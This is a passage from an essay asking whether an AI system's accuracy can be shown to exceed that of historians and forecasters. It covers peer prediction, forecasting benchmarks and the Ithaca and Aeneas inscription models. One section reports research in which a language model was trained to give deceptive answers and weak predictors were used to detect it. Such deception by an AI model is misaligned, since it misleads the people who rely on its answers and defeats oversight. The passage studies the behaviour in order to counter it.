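| Closeness to the superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 |
| Closeness to the real outcome (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did about as well as people who tried to match reality. The first group did slightly worse (−0.51 compared with −0.61) on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible.

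Lehmann points out that this experiment didn't really test reciprocal scoring. The participants had to predict the forecasts of a panel of famously good forecasters, whom they could reasonably trust more than themselves. Two equally skilled teams trying to predict each other's forecasts might behave differently.

The other study used two such teams, each with about a dozen forecasters who had excellent records. In August 2020, both teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or policy packages. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies by lives saved in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Both thought the most effective option would be a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they estimated would prevent more than 40,000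 deaths.

Nobody can check those 13 estimates, because the policies never took effect in the form described. The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the real number was about 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The real number for 2020 was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they hadn't ruled it out. Keeping the teams apart could stop them from copying each other, but it couldn't make their errors independent, because they had read the same epidemiological models and the same news. Their agreement about the policies is therefore some evidence that they answered carefully, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

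*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the same approach for threats to humanity's survival, where forecasters may have to wait decades to learn the outcome. But this kind of scoring can penalise an expert for using knowledge that others lack. If she has good reason to believe that the chance of a disaster is 80%, but expects the other team to say 30%, she scores best by saying 30%. Lehmann gives an everyday example of a game that rewards players for giving a picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know which kind it is.

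Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most of the relevant information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if an AI system has noticed something that no human forecaster would notice, each person's chance of noticing it is zero, and a larger team doesn't help.

### Markets that settle themselves

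Prediction markets normally pay out once it is known whether an event happened. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that can pay out even if the answer is never known. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last forecast then takes the place of the answer, and the market pays earlier participants according to how far they moved the forecast towards it. The last few participants receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by influencing the final forecast.

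This design gives people a reason to reveal what only they know, since later participants can see their forecast and learn from it. If the final forecaster is *r*% confident, moving the market from 50% to 80% earns

*r* × ln(0.8/0.5) + (1 − *r*) × ln(0.2/0.5)

with *r* written as a fraction. Suppose a system finds new evidence and raises the forecast to 80%. If later participants accept this and the market closes at 75%, the system gains 0.12. If they dismiss it as a malfunction and the market returns to 50%, the system loses 0.22, even if it was right.

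Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Their proof assumes that participants share a common prior, reason perfectly, and each have at least a little independent information. Participants must also know what kinds of evidence the others might have, so that they can infer from a forecast what the forecaster saw. Later participants may ignore a forecast that fits none of those possibilities. Historians might similarly ignore a system's confident claim if they couldn't follow the grounds for it.

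### Can a weak model score a stronger one?

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate "predictor" model then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that supplied the helpful answer earns

log P(target's answer, given the helper's answer) − log P(target's answer)

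If reading the helper's answer raises the probability from 10% to 20%, the helper scores log 2. Across all the pairs, models that give more informative answers should score higher.

Slides in which Qiu and colleagues present the work explain the reasoning with a question from the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam. It asked how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the large circumference is three times the small one and going around the large circle adds one more turn. The person who set the question got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that most people will give the obvious answer, 3, but people who say 3 won't expect anyone to say 4. That difference can reveal who understands the problem, even to someone who can't solve it, and even when the official answer key is wrong.

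Qiu and colleagues report that the predictor can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Retraining with a predictor of only 135 million parameters restored most of the accuracy the larger model had lost. When the researchers asked a model to judge answers directly, it did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the predictor.

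Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong predictor can often work out the answer alone, so another model's answer changes its predictions little. A weak predictor has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer makes its predictions much better and a deceptive one makes them much worse.

These results are mainly about honesty. To check accuracy, the researchers needed correct answers, so they used 37,079 questions from existing tests in subjects such as mathematics, science, law and philosophy. They hid the answer keys from the scoring and used them only for the comparison. Every question had an answer that a program could verify, and none came from a dispute among experts. The table shows how closely the models' average scores in each subject area tracked their real accuracy:

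| Subject | Correlation of score with accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All non-STEM subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The scores worked best in subjects that already have good answer keys. In the humanities they did not track accuracy, even on exam questions with agreed answers, and there is little reason to expect better on questions that historians dispute. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models share more background beliefs in technical subjects, which would help because the method relies on a common prior. They also prove that the method can work with different priors if the pool of models is large and varied enough.

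The scores tracked correctness less well for individual answers than for averages. The best correlation with correctness was 0.19, using a predictor with half a billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the correlation was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. Asking a model of that size to judge the answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24. Qiu and colleagues correctly explain that such correlations are always low when each answer is either right or wrong, but that can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

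The scores also depended on how many models were deceptive. In a group of four copies of one model, a 7-billion-parameter predictor gave the deceptive copies lower scores when there was one, and higher scores when there were two or three. A smaller predictor was less affected by the number of deceptive copies.

### A system that is right when every expert is wrong

In the first section's example, the answer key was the majority vote of three independent experts, and a system that was always right scored lower than one that copied the vote. Agreement rates give a more accurate estimate of the perfect system's accuracy. The three experts, each right 80% of the time, agree with one another on 68% of questions, and the system agrees with each of them on 80%. The corrected rates are 0.36 and 0.6, so the square of the system's competence is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.36 = 1, which correctly puts its accuracy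 at 100%. So if experts make independent mistakes, their answers can show that a system is more accurate than any of them.

Trusting the system over all the experts on a particular question is harder to justify. Each expert has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, so three who agree have combined odds of 64 to 1. A system with an estimated accuracy of 99% has odds of 99 to 1, narrowly better than theirs, but at 98% its odds fall to 49 to 1, which is worse. To outweigh ten such experts, it would need odds of about a million to one.

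Those odds are reasonable if the experts' mistakes are independent, because ten independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on only one question in ten million. But when every expert on a subject is wrong, it is probably because they share a mistake. They may all trust the same forged charter or faulty theory, for example. The methods based on agreement assume that this doesn't happen, so they fail when we would most want to believe the system.

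The calculation can rank a perfect system below fallible experts. Suppose two historians are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, while a system is always right. The historians agree with each other on every question and with the system on 80% of them, so the calculation rates the historians at 100% and the system at 80%. The same answers would appear if the historians were always right and the system were right 80% of the time, so no analysis of those answers alone could tell the two situations apart.

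Asking experts to predict each other's answers doesn't show whether a lone dissenting system is right either. If a hundred historians say yes, a system says no, and nobody predicted a single no, then "no" is surprisingly popular with 1% of the vote. But it would be just as surprisingly popular if the system had picked "no" at random. Prelec and colleagues' rule needs enough people to have the rare knowledge that it shows in the vote shares. Qiu and colleagues concede in their slides that their method gives someone no incentive to report information she knows only she has. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that she can never be sure she is the only one, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

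### Models that learned from the same texts

An AI system that learns history from historians' books will also learn some of their mistakes, and agreement-based methods can give it a higher score for repeating them. Suppose that, on three-quarters of the questions, a system copies the majority answer of the same three independent experts, and that it answers the rest independently with 80% accuracy. Its real accuracy is 87%, but it agrees with each expert on 80% of questions, as the perfect system did, so the pairwise calculation also rates it at 100%. Someone who examined the full pattern of votes might be able to tell the two systems apart, because the copying system contradicts a unanimous panel on 2.7% of questions and the perfect one on only 0.8%.

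Asking several models instead of one doesn't help much if they learned from the same texts. Suppose a group of models agree on 95% of questions, and each agrees with a historian on 75%. If their mistakes are all independent, the models are about 97% accurate and the historian 76%. But if the models share most of their mistakes, they could be 80% accurate and the historian 92%, with the same agreement rates. Fifty more such models would make the first interpretation look more convincing but no more likely. Models from one company can be especially alike. In Gao and Xiao's trading experiment, nearly all the Codex agents chose the same measure of volume.

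Using models from different companies may reduce the problem, but those companies train on many of the same books and websites. A better approach is to test the models on questions from the same field that have known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. If two models are each wrong on 20% of yes/no questions and their mistakes are independent, they should both be wrong on about 4%. If they are both wrong on 15%, their agreement on the disputed questions deserves much less weight. This test assumes that the models share mistakes as often on disputed questions as on settled ones. They may well share more on disputed questions, because the books have already been corrected on the settled ones.

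## Can a forecasting record stand in for an answer key?

A system tested on settled questions may have already read the answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people and AI systems to forecast future events, then scoring all the forecasts on the same terms once the outcomes are known. A strong forecasting record can also seem like a reason to trust someone on questions that will never be settled. If one economist keeps predicting recessions correctly and another keeps missing them, most of us would be more likely to believe the first about what caused the last recession.

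A forecasting record can stand in for an answer key only if the system forecasts better than the experts and that advantage carries over to disputed questions. There is plenty of evidence about how well AI systems forecast, but very little about whether the skill carries over.

### Scoring experts on what can be checked

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began keeping records of forecasts because experts disagreed. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that in the 1980s, respected analysts held such different views of how the Cold War was going that Tetlock wondered what the word "expert" meant. He asked 284 experts for forecasts about politics and economics that could later be checked, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. On average, the experts were no more accurate than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, a comparison Harford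 repeats, but those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

These results are a good reason to distrust a confident expert's forecasts, but a weaker reason to distrust her account of past events. A specialist who failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union may still know better than anyone why the Soviets invaded Afghanistan.

Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. His team entered forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies and identified the "superforecasters". *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the team's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

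The mathematician Roger Cooke turned track records into a rule for deciding how much each expert's opinion should count. Governments and engineers have used his method, called the Classical Model, to estimate risks from volcanoes and ageing dams. Besides the questions that matter, the experts answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 5% chance of being above the high one, and an even chance of being on either side of the middle one. Her weight is then

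weight = calibration × information

or zero if her calibration falls below a cutoff. Information measures how narrow her ranges are. Calibration is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match the expected 5–45–45–5 split at least as badly as she did. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. The usual cutoff is whichever one gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

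Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. The truth falls below the first expert's low value twice and above her high value twice, and the other 16 true answers are split evenly around her middle values. Her calibration score is 0.62. The second expert is overconfident, and the truth falls outside his ranges ten times, five on each side. His score is 0.00014. Even if his narrow ranges give him three times her information score, her answers get about 1,500 times the weight of his.

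Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. The benefit came from narrower ranges, while equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-out questions.

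This is decent evidence that a record on some questions helps predict performance on others. But the held-out questions were also seed questions from the same field, with known answers. Nobody could run the test on the questions the experts had come to answer, because those answers were still unknown.

### Have AI forecasters caught up with the best humans?

Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to compare how well AI systems and people forecast future events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

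The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (p = 0.41). That figure was 16% and 15% for two xAI entries and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

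A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a small test can also give one when they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute described its results only as more consistent with parity than with AI doing better. Harford reports that by September the overall scores were 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the general public. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

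Also in September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times adds that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the contest covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

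Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison. A team of ten "Pros", people with excellent records on the site, forecasts the same questions as a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots"). Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that organisers pick the bots by their scores on other questions and hide the Pros' forecasts from them. On a yes/no question, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

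so zero is a tie and negative scores favour the Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 41% to an outcome to which the Pros gave 50%. At −0.26, the two probabilities are almost identical, and the difference is far from significant (p = 0.935). Pros did, however, take the top four individual places in the summer ranking. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, claims that AI systems "equal or beat" the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. There is good support for "equal" but still little evidence for "beat".

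### An old human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI systems even equal superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company also thinks many of the questions are unlike the problems decision-makers bring to it because their answers are too easy to look up.

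The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects these to bring the comparison up to date but not to fix its flaw, unless the forecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts.

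A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. The complaint matters less for a system like Cassi's, which combines several models.

The Metaculus results partly address Good Judgment's objection. The Pros make new forecasts every season and can discuss them with one another, yet the bots have almost caught up with them. (Good Judgment cites Metaculus as reporting that the Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true until 2025.) But the Pros have only three days for each question, so nobody has tested the bots against a team that keeps updating for months.

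Good Judgment has some evidence that such a team would be hard to beat. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 US elections with prices on the prediction market Polymarket the day before the vote. The comparison didn't include an AI system. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, counting one undecided race as a Democratic win. About three-quarters of that gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the Democrats a better chance than the market did and the Democrats won. The superforecasters may have made one good judgement about the Democrats' national standing that counted three times.

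### Copying the market

On market questions, ForecastBench gives each entrant the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked how many of 527 entrants added anything to the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus allowed for running 527 tests, since some entrants would look good by luck. An entrant who copied the displayed market price would have scored about 70.9. In August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

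The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. Tested on their own, both did beat it (p = 0.017 for the superforecasters and 0.004 for Cassi's system), and Dominus argues that testing them this way is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so comparing them with Cassi's system isn't biased in that respect. But the two never answered the same market questions. The superforecasters' score comes from 57 questions asked in 2024.

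The published scores can also mislead when compared over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in spring 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traces the fall to the scale, which depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.

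Whether a system copies market prices matters for disputed questions because they have no price to copy. ForecastBench runs its own basic versions of various models with and without the market price. The typical score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50%. These basic versions don't search the news, so the best systems would lose less without the price. In a dispute among historians, the closest equivalent to a price is the historians' pooled opinion, and a system that repeats it is exactly as accurate as the pool.

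### From forecasts to disputed questions

Suppose a system really is a better forecaster than the experts. Let *r* be the probability that its advantage carries over to some class of disputed questions. If it doesn't carry over, suppose the system and the experts are equally likely to be the more accurate. The system is then better on the disputed questions with probability

*r* + (1 − *r*)/2

If *r* is 0.3, this is 0.3 + 0.35, or 65%. If *r* is 0.9, it is 95%. A perfect forecasting record could therefore justify near-certainty or little more than a guess, depending on *r*, which the record doesn't contain.

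The formula assumes that the system is definitely the better forecaster. If that has only a probability *s*, the result becomes ½ + *r*(*s* − ½):

| Chance that the system is the better forecaster | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 65% | 95% |
| 80% | 59% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the summer 2026 results, the best AI team is close to the bottom row when compared with Metaculus Pros. Even if forecasting skill carried over almost perfectly to disputed questions, a tie with the Pros would give no reason to prefer the system's opinion to theirs. The best systems belong much nearer the top row when compared with the general public.

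The assumption of even odds may also be too generous, because the habits that make someone a good forecaster sometimes make her worse at something else. If *r* is 0.3 and the system has only a 30% chance of being better when its advantage doesn't carry over, its overall chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%, even if it is certainly the better forecaster.

### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Nobody can measure *r* directly for disputed questions, because that would require knowing the answers. Researchers can only measure how well skill carries over between kinds of questions with known answers, then judge how closely disputed questions resemble them.

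Questions that experts dispute don't much resemble forecasting questions, because contest organisers screen out disputed questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026), a good question must have an objective answer by the end of 2027 and a source that settles it. "Will 2027 be especially hot?" is a poor question by this standard, and "Was Germany the main cause of the war?" would be a much worse one.

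The tournaments that produced the superforecasters also covered a narrow range of questions. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the organisers chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect the advantage of superforecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but say no one knows how quickly. So Tetlock, who invented the method, doesn't assume that the skill carries over even to other forecasts.

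Forecasting skill does seem to last over somewhat longer periods. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The longest test covers 25 years. In 2023 Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on borders. This is the most encouraging evidence that accuracy carries over from short-run questions to long-run ones, since specialists' advantage over five years was a sign of accuracy that lasted. But their advantage didn't extend from one topic in world politics to another,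 which suggests that a record in forecasting elections may be a poor guide to accuracy in a dispute over medieval charters.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, rival groups with equal forecasting records disagreed sharply about long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people in 2022, including superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, to forecast both near-term events and the risks up to 2100. The typical specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

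By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall and both clearly beat educated members of the public. That makes *s* about one half in the formula, so the overall result can't help anyone choose between 3% and 0.38%, however well forecasting skill carries over. It does give a reason to prefer either group's view to the public's.

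Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Forecasters have kept doing so, according to a post on Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. The post describes this as another failure. Some experts its author consulted weren't worried. They reasoned that forecasts of 95% should fail one time in twenty, and that advances in AI tend to happen together, so several years of misses may be one piece of bad luck.

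Others suspected that the usual forecasting method is wrong for AI progress. Good forecasters typically start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case. This works well for elections and wars but badly when a trend is producing results with no precedent, where people with a big theory about the trend may do better. If so, the habits that win forecasting tournaments make forecasts about AI progress worse, and when skill fails to carry over, the forecaster with the better record has a less than even chance of being more accurate. Disputed questions could easily include more subjects like this, and nobody would notice without outcomes to check the forecasts against.

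AI systems have also forecast less accurately when the form of the question changed. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

All this leaves *r* very uncertain, though more so for some disputes than others. It should be fairly high for questions such as whether a country's inflation will prove temporary, where experts disagree now but an answer will arrive later. It should be lower for the death toll of a medieval famine, where a good answer depends on reading damaged records, which the forecaster has probably never practised with feedback. For the part of a dispute that concerns values, there may be nothing for the skill to carry over to.

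### How much is left to chance

Even a perfect forecaster can't know how a fair coin will land. If an event has a real chance *p* and someone forecasts *f*, her expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. For an event with a real chance of 30%, the best possible expected score is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 40% has an expected score of 0.22. With independent questions like this one, it would take about 340 for the average difference between the two forecasters' scores to reach twice its standard error, and the Metaculus comparison in spring 2026 used 99.

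AI systems and top humans could be tied because both are near the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on films' box-office takings. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, takes this as a sign that little room for improvement is left. The post replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues work to keep teams evenly matched. The markets' Brier score on sports was 0.04 better than always answering 50%, while the Pros' score on Metaculus, where most questions are about world events, was 0.13 better. The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

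Chance limits the accuracy of forecasts more than the accuracy of judgments about the past. Who killed the princes in the Tower is already fixed, so a system's accuracy on that question is limited only by the surviving evidence and how well it reads that evidence. Two forecasters who tie on elections because neither can foresee a late scandal might differ greatly in how well they judge whether a letter is forged. A tie on forecasts is therefore weak evidence of a tie on disputed questions about the past. Questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently are more like forecasts, because the best possible answer may be a probability.

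### Predicting what experts will think

Some disputed questions might never have an answer key, but experts' opinions about them can change, and surveys can measure the change. A tester could ask a system to predict what share of historians in 2040 will blame Richard III for the princes' deaths, then score the prediction against a survey taken that year.

There is a good argument that successfully forecasting changes in expert opinion would reveal accuracy. Experts who handle evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their own opinions will move. A historian who expects to give Richard's guilt a 45% chance in ten years should give it 45% today. If a system can reliably predict that historians will move from 60% to 45%, it may already have absorbed evidence that they will take years to accept. On Peirce's view of truth as the opinion that investigators would eventually reach, such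 a system would be ahead of them.

But opinion also moves for other reasons. Older professors retire, a popular book changes the fashion, or a university funds one school of thought and closes another. In 1950, a forecaster who understood the rocks could have predicted that geologists would accept moving continents. Another could have made the same prediction after noticing that younger geologists were more open to the idea, and both would have got full marks. A system that has read millions of academic articles might be excellent at spotting fashions but no better than anyone else at judging guilt. The score also rewards it for correctly predicting that experts will adopt a mistake. Reciprocal scoring has a similar fault, since it rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say.

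A widely used system could also help make its own predictions come true. Harford warns that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future, and historians may abandon a theory sooner if a system they consult predicts that they will.

Testers could reduce these problems by asking the system to predict why expert opinion will change as well as by how much. Suppose a system predicts that historians will turn against a confession attributed to Richard because a laboratory will date its ink to the seventeenth century. If the laboratory finds that, the system has correctly predicted a fact about the document and deserves credit whether or not the historians change their minds. If they change their minds before anyone tests the ink, the system has shown only that it can predict historians' opinions.

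## Can a system be shown to be more accurate than historians?

Dating the ink on a confession tests what historians believed about it against evidence they didn't have. Researchers can test an AI system the same way, either by withholding existing evidence and asking the system to predict what the evidence contains, or by recording the system's answers and waiting for new evidence to turn up.

Testing predictions about hidden evidence gives quicker results and works even for unsettled disputes. Suppose an archive holds a thousand unpublished letters about the outbreak of the First World War. A tester could pick fifty at random and ask the system and several historians to predict who wrote each one, when, and what the writer wanted. If the system's predictions were consistently better, that would show it had captured something about the crisis that the historians had missed, even though they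 would still disagree about who was to blame. Researchers have run tests of this kind on ancient inscriptions.

### Filling gaps in inscriptions

Ancient Greek cities carved laws, treaties and dedications in stone, and many of the stones are now broken or worn. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, describe Ithaca, a Google DeepMind system that fills the gaps and estimates each text's place and date of origin. They collected 78,608 Greek inscriptions from the seventh century BC to the fifth century AD and kept about a tenth of them for testing. They hid one to ten undamaged characters at a time and asked for the missing text. Restorations were checked against the hidden characters, so one could be right even if every scholar would have chosen a different one.

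Ithaca's successor for Latin is Aeneas. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), the company built it from a collection of more than 176,000 inscriptions, and 23 historians restored, placed and dated 60 texts, first alone and then with its help. The table combines the Ithaca results with the Aeneas dating scores from The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* and its restoration scores from ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*:

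| Test | Historians alone | Model alone | Historians with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greek gaps filled exactly (Ithaca) | 25.3% | 61.8% | 71.7% |
| Character error rate, Greek (Ithaca) | 59.6% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Character error rate, Latin (Aeneas) | 39% | above 21% | 21% |
| Average dating error, Latin (Aeneas) | 31 years | 13 years | 14 years |

(The character error rate is the number of single-character changes needed to correct a restoration, divided by the length of the gap.)

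Both models were clearly more accurate than the people who took the tests, but those people were a modest baseline. The historians compared with Ithaca were two graduate students who made about 50 restorations in two hours. Assael and colleagues place them above the average ancient historian but below the few established specialists, and say that the experiment isn't a direct comparison of humans and machines. As the ancient historian Trevor Evans (2025) points out in *AI for the ancient world*, the Aeneas group ranged from master's students to professors and worked under time pressure.

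The dating scores have another weakness, because the dates treated as correct came from historians. The historians who were tested missed those dates by 31 years, but the scholars who published them could spend months on an inscription and often knew where it was found and what else lay nearby. So Aeneas is better than a hurried historian at predicting what specialists concluded, which doesn't make it better than the specialists. If a specialist has misdated a tombstone, Aeneas loses marks for dating it correctly. The scoring can also be very lenient. In the Ithaca test, if scholars dated a text to 300–250 BC, an estimate anywhere in those fifty years counted as perfect.

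Newer systems restore Greek inscriptions more accurately than Ithaca. In *Stoicheia*, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) tested three systems on the same 3,000 gaps from Ithaca's test set. Ithaca filled 63.0% exactly, its Aeneas-based successor 64.0%, and their own system, Stoicheia, 74.5%. On six inscriptions that scholars edited only after the developers had collected the training data, the scores fell to 48.4%, 53.0% and 64.4%. Those six texts may be harder. Without historians' scores on the same gaps, we can't tell whether the systems' advantage over people shrinks on new material.

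Artificial gaps also don't perfectly imitate real damage. Much of a Roman inscription is formula, which a historian can often restore without help. Historians often most want to know the names and numbers. The writer Jason Colavito told The Debrief that when he removed parts of a complete inscription, Aeneas restored common words correctly but was "not even close" on names and numbers.

### When did Athens issue its imperial decrees?

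In the fifth century BC, Athens turned an alliance of Greek cities into an empire. Its decrees show how it treated its allies, but many are undated. Scholars long dated these by the shape of the letter sigma, which Athenian masons carved with three strokes in earlier texts and four in later ones. Scholars believed no public document with the three-stroke form was later than 446/5 BC (the Athenian year began in summer, so each one overlaps two of ours).

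A few historians objected that the early dates didn't fit ancient accounts of Athenian policy. In 1990, photo-enhancement and laser scanning confirmed that a decree about Egesta, a city in Sicily, dated from 418 BC, not 458, even though it had the three-stroke sigma. Scholars then proposed later dates for other decrees.

Assael and colleagues removed the disputed decrees from Ithaca's data, trained it on everything else, and asked it to date them. For these 21 inscriptions, its estimates were on average 5 years away from the newly proposed dates, while the traditional dates were 27 years away. Two of the best-known decrees concern an oath of loyalty by the city of Chalcis and the collection of tribute:

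| Decree | Traditional date | Newly proposed date | Ithaca's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chalcis | 446/5 BC | 424/3 BC | 420 BC |
| Kleinias (tribute) | 448/7 BC | 425/4 BC | 424 BC |

There is a good case for treating this as new evidence. Ithaca's input is modern transcriptions, which write both forms of sigma as the same letter, so it couldn't apply the disputed rule to these decrees and dated them by their wording. Any influence from the rule would have come through the dates of the other inscriptions and favoured the traditional view.

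But the result may have a simpler explanation. Removing the disputed decrees also removed examples with early dates, and a system with few early decrees to learn from might date any Athenian decree to the 420s. None of Ithaca's estimates was earlier than 433 BC, and their average was 421 BC. Answering "421 BC" every time would have come within about four years of the new dates for the Chalcis, Kleinias and Egesta decrees. To rule out this explanation, testers could hide decrees securely dated to the 450s and check whether Ithaca puts them there.

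A physical examination supports the new date for the Egesta decree, but the new dates for Chalcis and Kleinias are proposals by scholars on one side of the dispute. Ithaca ignores letter shapes, and its estimates agree with that side's dates. This is some evidence for the later dates, but it doesn't prove that Ithaca dates decrees better than historians do.

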